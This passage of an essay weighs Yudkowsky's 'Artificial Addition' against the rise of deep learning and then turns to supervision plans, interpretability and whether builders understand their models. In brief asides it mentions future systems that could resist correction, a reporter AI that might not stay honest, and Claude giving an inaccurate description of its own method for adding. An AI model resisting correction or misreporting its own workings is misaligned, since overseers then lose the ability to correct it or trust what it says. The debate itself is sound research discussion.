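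Critics doubt that supervision addresses the central difficulty. *Wonder about the hard parts of the alignment problem* compares the plan to blocking particular ways a system could go wrong without considering where the whole system is heading. Soares raised a related problem with using one AI to report what another knows. If the stronger AI develops its own concepts, the reporter may stop understanding them. If the reporter keeps up, someone has to make sure that it stays honest too.

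Carlsmith's version does fairly well on the question about being wrong, since developers can test AI researchers on problems whose answers they know and see whether bad work gets past the reviewers. Good results on these tests would be less reassuring about conceptual problems nobody has solved. The plan is a reasonable way to look for a missing insight, as long as its supporters recognize that the insight still has to be found.

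### Objections to the test

The three questions need not condemn unfinished work, because a researcher can name a gap without having filled it. In his survey, Soares gave Wentworth's project credit even though he expected it to fail. This reasoning doesn't defend Yudkowsky's line that an idea won't work until its author knows it will. That standard would have ruled out Pearl's early attempts, because he could not have shown that his networks would work before he had them.

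It is also hard to tell when someone has found the missing insight. The philosophers in the parable feel that they understand numbers perfectly well. Soares admitted in 2018 that outsiders would have to judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract arguments rather than practical demonstrations. He added that the result of clearing up a confusion usually sounds obvious once stated. His best example was logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. He wrote that a few years earlier nobody could write down a theory of how to do this even in principle, and now people could.

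A better sign is whether other people can use the idea. Soares illustrated this with the physicist Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations and intuitions about electromagnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Faraday's discoveries also show that useful work can come before clear concepts. But in the same 2018 post, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its new results private by default, partly because they might help people build more powerful AI. He accepted that the institute would lose scientific feedback. The policy also removed the best available check on whether the researchers had become less confused or only felt that they had.

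Barnett and colleagues object that claims built on theory can go entirely untested. They accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of making predictions only about future superintelligent systems and then explaining every new observation after the fact. They think the existing evidence counts against Yudkowsky and Soares. OpenAI's models, they argue, became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5, and OpenAI achieved this by releasing models, observing problems and patching them, without discovering any key to alignment.

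Readers who defended the book replied that some dangers would appear only in very capable systems, and that a sound argument about the future still counts. Soares had said in 2022 that his view did not predict much more warning than people had at the time. That position is consistent, but it makes his view hard to correct if it is mistaken. The record of patching does not settle the question either, because it comes from systems that could not effectively resist correction, and Soares's prediction is about systems that could. The record does count against any claim that developers can make no progress on AI behaviour until they have the missing insight. People who say the insight is indispensable should have to say what they would expect to see if they were wrong, as they ask others to do.

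## The objection from deep learning, and the replies

The second moral of *Artificial Addition* implies that engineers who don't understand intelligence will not manage to build it. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, seems to have refuted that prediction. In the parable, one foolish speaker wants a machine to learn from examples, as children do, and another wants it to learn language and then pick up facts from the Web. A third blames past failures on a lack of computing power, and a fourth would train neural networks without understanding how they work. Together, these proposals describe fairly well how companies made today's AI systems, which are neural networks that learned from enormous quantities of text, much of it from the Web, on far more powerful computers than anyone had in 2007.

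Such systems now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

In December 2012, before most of this had happened, a reader objected that machine learning already produced algorithms that nobody understood and that outperformed other methods. The comment was on MinibearRex's *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2012), a post that reopened discussion of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay. The reader's complaint was that Yudkowsky presented his preference for understanding first as a certainty, not that he held it.

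The objection doesn't vindicate every speaker in the parable. The one who wants to store enough common-sense facts was describing symbolic AI, and hand-typed facts contributed almost nothing to the success of language models.

### Why arithmetic may be the wrong comparison

*The world where LLMs are possible*, a 2023 post by an admirer of the essay, tries to locate the mistake. The writer thinks Yudkowsky's scorn was reasonable if the goal really was addition. On this view, language is an indirect and inexact way to do sums. The machine would also need induction, the ability to infer rules from examples, to learn addition from a collection of sums, and it would be easier to work out the rule and build it in. Addition is also simpler than language, so people who can't build an adder are unlikely to build a machine that understands English.

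None of this applies to intelligence because, unlike addition, intelligence includes language and induction. Building a machine that understands language is an unnecessary step toward a calculator, but it may be most of the work of building a general AI, especially since people have written down so much of what they know.

Arithmetic is also a part of intelligence, yet pocket calculators did not bring researchers close to general AI, so being a part of intelligence can't be the whole explanation. Text is unusual because it covers so many subjects. A network gets better at predicting the next word of a chemistry textbook by learning some chemistry, and the next word of a detective story by learning something about people's motives, so one simple task trains many abilities.

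The writer suspects that Yudkowsky believed intelligence has a simple core, perhaps one that probability theory could express, from which language and everything else would follow. In that case, arithmetic would have been a good comparison. The writer allows that such a core may still exist. Robin Hanson had raised the same doubt in 2008, in reply to *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*. He wrote that some systems are just a mass of details, and that the record of powerful insights in AI did not look encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone will find them in reasonable time.

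### Computing power, ingenuity and balloons

Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), drew a related conclusion from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained expert knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concluded that general methods that can use more computation win in the long run, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He thought the contents of minds were endlessly complex, so researchers should build in only the methods for discovering them.

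Sutton's argument is closer to Yudkowsky's position than it looks. The losing researchers in Sutton's examples resemble the experts who type sums into the calculators, and Sutton wanted AI systems that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", which matches the first moral of Yudkowsky's essay. Sutton disagrees with the second moral because he thinks researchers need a good general learning method but not a theory of what the machine will learn.

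Sutton's history also supports the speaker's claim that past efforts lacked computing power. The precision of that speaker's forecast is still silly, but 2031 is no longer an unreasonable year to predict. Hans Moravec used similar reasoning in a 1988 book to predict human-equivalent machines in about forty years, and that forecast has held up better than most.

Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. Engineers designed convolutional networks, then the standard kind for images, so that the network would not have to learn that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. People also labelled the training images and chose the structure of each network. Where they left something out, the results could be poor. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit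 sign. Brooks blamed the network's lack of colour constancy, the ability to recognise a colour under different lighting, since people know that stop signs are red. He added that a person may need only a handful of examples where a network needs millions or more.

Brooks was right that buying computers isn't enough to get a capable network. But most of the ingenuity he listed is knowledge of how to make networks learn. Language models need less of it in one respect, because their basic training uses the next word of the text as the right answer and so requires no labels. Their builders were very skilled, but they didn't have the theory of intelligence that Yudkowsky thought they would need.

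Another argument concerns flight. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know is that birds somehow fly, and that you need the concept of aerodynamic lift. A critic on LessWrong answered that people had seen many other things in the air, including leaves, smoke and cloth floating above a fire. The Montgolfier brothers' balloons rose even though the brothers thought smoke, not heat, lifted them. The critic also reversed Yudkowsky's order, arguing that people need plenty of observations and working devices before they can find the principle.

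The hot-air balloon is an even better counterexample than the critic claimed, because it floats as a cork does in water and doesn't use aerodynamic lift. The Montgolfier brothers succeeded with a method that someone studying wings would have missed, and they could tell whether a balloon worked by watching it. However, a balloon goes where the wind takes it, and Yudkowsky's defenders could fairly reply that steering is the part that needs a theory.

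Existing theory can also mislead. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *On being wrong about AI* that hardly anyone had foreseen what neural networks would do from about 2012 on. In a comment on his post, the learning theorist Misha Belkin recalled that researchers in 2010 thought they understood learning reasonably well, and that their theory suggested such progress should be impossible. A reader of "Artificial Addition" had noticed a related puzzle in 2007. Theory seemed to require a learning system to be fairly simple to handle new cases, yet the brain has trillions of connections and handles them very well. Engineers who had waited for a solution would have waited a long time. Aaronson thinks there is still no explanation of deep learning that would predict which abilities appear at which network size.

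### What Yudkowsky said about neural networks

Yudkowsky accepted that copying the brain or simulating evolution would eventually produce AI, and he wrote that believing one can build AI without understanding it is "not necessarily false". His 2008 list of proposals also included running the best available neural networks on a computer as powerful as the brain, but he did not say that this would work.

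Three weeks earlier, Yudkowsky had written more about neural networks in "Logical or Connectionist AI?". According to a summary reproduced in *Seq Rerun Logical or Connectionist AI?* (MinibearRex, 2012), its main point is that symbolic AI and neural networks are just two designs out of many. Yudkowsky praised the mathematics of neural networks and agreed that they worked well on a wide class of problems. He thought they were easier to analyse than symbolic programs, because more of the work happened on the chip, where he could see it. He wrote in a comment under the post, "I'm no fan of neurons," and in the post itself he objected to people who marketed neural networks as a revolution after thirty years without real AI, though he added that this record proved nothing by itself.

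Yudkowsky (2008) was much more worried in a book chapter published that year, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". He called neural networks opaque, since their users have no idea how they reach decisions, and said that nobody could easily make them less so. He added that the people who had spent decades improving them were not thinking about the long-term safety of AI. His nightmare was that powerful, publicly available techniques would be able to produce AI but not safe AI, and that researchers would have to redo thirty years of work to fix this. The passage holds up well today, and it shows that he took seriously the possibility that such techniques would become powerful.

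In 2023, Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he used to say stacking more layers of transformers would not lead all the way to AGI, but that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had gone further than he thought the method could. When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes. He had expected several more discoveries like the transformer and then a final one that produced something clearly general. Instead, GPT-4 was probably much the same design as its predecessor with about twenty times the computing power.

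Aaronson likewise remembers Yudkowsky expecting someone to find a revolutionary "key" to AI. Yudkowsky was wrong about how AI would come, but he was closer to the truth than Aaronson about whether it was coming. Aaronson admits he was mistaken when he told Yudkowsky in 2009 that human-level AI might be thousands of years away.

### Was he attacking the networks or the arguments for them?

Some defenders say that Yudkowsky attacked only bad arguments for neural networks. He was right that a network doesn't become intelligent because it looks a bit like a brain, and a person can consistently believe something while thinking that most people believe it for poor reasons. The defenders also point to his conversation with the man who admired networks because nobody knew how they solved problems. Yudkowsky said that not knowing how was bad, but he didn't deny that the networks solved problems.

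One critic disputed this by collecting Yudkowsky's remarks from the period and asking how likely someone who expected neural networks to succeed would be to make each one. Yudkowsky noted that the idea had been around for three decades and there was "still no general intelligence". He also imagined someone building a network as parallel and complicated as the brain and waiting for intelligence to emerge, and wrote, "And nothing happens. Why should it?" These remarks are much more natural from someone who doubted that the method would work. "Artificial Addition" contains the line "And yet somehow the clever ideas never work", which is about results rather than the quality of anyone's reasoning.

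A defender suggested that Yudkowsky might have hidden any optimism about neural networks because he considered them dangerous. The critic replied that Yudkowsky could have said nothing instead of disparaging them. The critic added that he could also have published a cryptographic hash of his prediction and revealed the text later, which would have proved his foresight without helping anyone build the networks.

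Another critic complained that Yudkowsky often wrote too loosely to be checked, so his defenders can always find a sense in which he was right. The critic compared this to excusing early official claims that masks don't stop COVID by pointing out that many people wear poor masks badly. The complaint is fair. Yudkowsky said such plans never work, and if the success of neural networks doesn't count against that claim, it is hard to see what would. He himself has admitted that he was wrong about transformers.

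### New designs and expensive searches

A stronger reply is that the networks of 2007 were not yet the ones that worked. In the simplest kind, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, and these networks did not scale well. Researchers had to find better structures, such as convolutional networks for images and, in 2017, the transformer, so "just train a neural network" was not a complete plan in 2007. But supporters of neural networks were right that the approach deserved more research. They never expected experiments that had already failed to start working. In the same discussion, a defender accepted that the supporters' being right counts against Yudkowsky's judgement of which research would work, though not of which would be safe.

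Others reply that people still haven't built intelligence, because gradient descent, the procedure that trains the networks, built it for them. Suppose a network makes a prediction by multiplying its only weight, *w*, by 2, and the right answer is 6. If *w* starts at 1, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the error there as −16, so increasing *w* will reduce the error. If each step moves *w* by a tenth of the slope, it goes to 2.6, then 2.92, then 2.98, and the prediction approaches 6. No programmer had to know that the best weight was 3. A real network may have billions of weights, and a method called backpropagation finds the slope for every one of them in one sweep back through the layers.

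Evolution has no gradient to follow, so it has to try changes and see which survive. Gradient descent is far more efficient, but it still needs a vast amount of data and computation. Defenders therefore say Yudkowsky was right that building something without understanding it is inefficient. That claim is reasonable, but much weaker than "Until you know your idea will work, it won't." The history can also be read as showing that researchers did find an important insight, but that it was about learning, and it let them train a machine to add without first discovering that numbers have digits.

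### Capability and safety

The remaining reply is that Yudkowsky's lesson holds for making AI safe, even if it fails for making AI capable. Training measures errors, so a developer who doesn't understand a network can still see it improve at a task and continue training. But safety also depends on what a system will do in situations nobody has tested, and a developer can't learn that from test scores.

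Yudkowsky was already making this reply before he lost the argument about capability. In the 2008 conversation, he said that even if people could build AI without understanding it, they could not predict a good outcome, and for all they knew it would "go out and slaughter orphans". But the reply changes the subject, because "Artificial Addition" is about why the machines don't work and never discusses whether they might be dangerous. His remark about aerodynamic lift was also about getting a machine to fly.

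A commenter on LessWrong objected that people there had first said neural networks couldn't work because nobody understood them, and later said nobody could trust them for the same reason. In the commenter's view, they had underestimated both times how much researchers do understand. The critic who collected the quotations thought Yudkowsky's later arguments about alignment repeated his earlier mistake of assuming that a machine must copy the brain closely to share one of its important properties. Yudkowsky had argued that gradient descent would not produce a mind with human-like values, partly because evolution shaped human brains by a very different process.

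The comparison gives readers a reason to judge Yudkowsky's arguments about safety on their merits and to give little weight to his confidence. It doesn't refute those arguments, since someone can be wrong about what networks can do and still be right that they are dangerous.

### Do the builders understand their systems now?

The blogger kripken (2026) describes a dispute over whether anyone understands neural networks. In the preprint *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Olivia Guest, Nancy Abigail Nuñez Hernández and Mark Blokpoel argue that people know how the networks work and what they are for, because people designed and built them. Guest and her colleagues are right that people know the networks' structure and training procedure. But an engineer can know every circuit in a computer without knowing what an unfamiliar program does, and a neural network's program is in weights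 that no person wrote.

The heads of three leading AI companies have agreed with the doubters. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Sam Altman of OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that the field does not understand current AI systems, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so in 2025.

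Interpretability research has begun to explain how the networks compute. The studies of addition show that researchers can work out the whole method of a very small network, but only parts of what happens inside a large language model.

Yudkowsky was therefore right in 2008 that seeing inside a network would not be easy, though it has proved possible in places. Knowing what particular neurons do still leaves much unexplained, just as a list of job titles in a large company doesn't show how the company reached a particular decision.

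Nor can developers simply ask a model how it works. Claude, for example, described the schoolbook way of adding when it had used another.

Yudkowsky and Soares still think people could understand intelligence. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the same companion site, points out that in science, claims that something is beyond explanation have a very poor record. The success of deep learning doesn't contradict their view, since it shows only that engineers could build capable machines without understanding intelligence.

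Yudkowsky's deletion test shows the limits of what a model's builders know. If a company lost all of a model's weights, its engineers could train another of about the same ability because they know how to run the training. They couldn't work out the lost weights from what they know about how the old model worked. The new model would have different weights, and the engineers would have to repeat their studies and tests on it.
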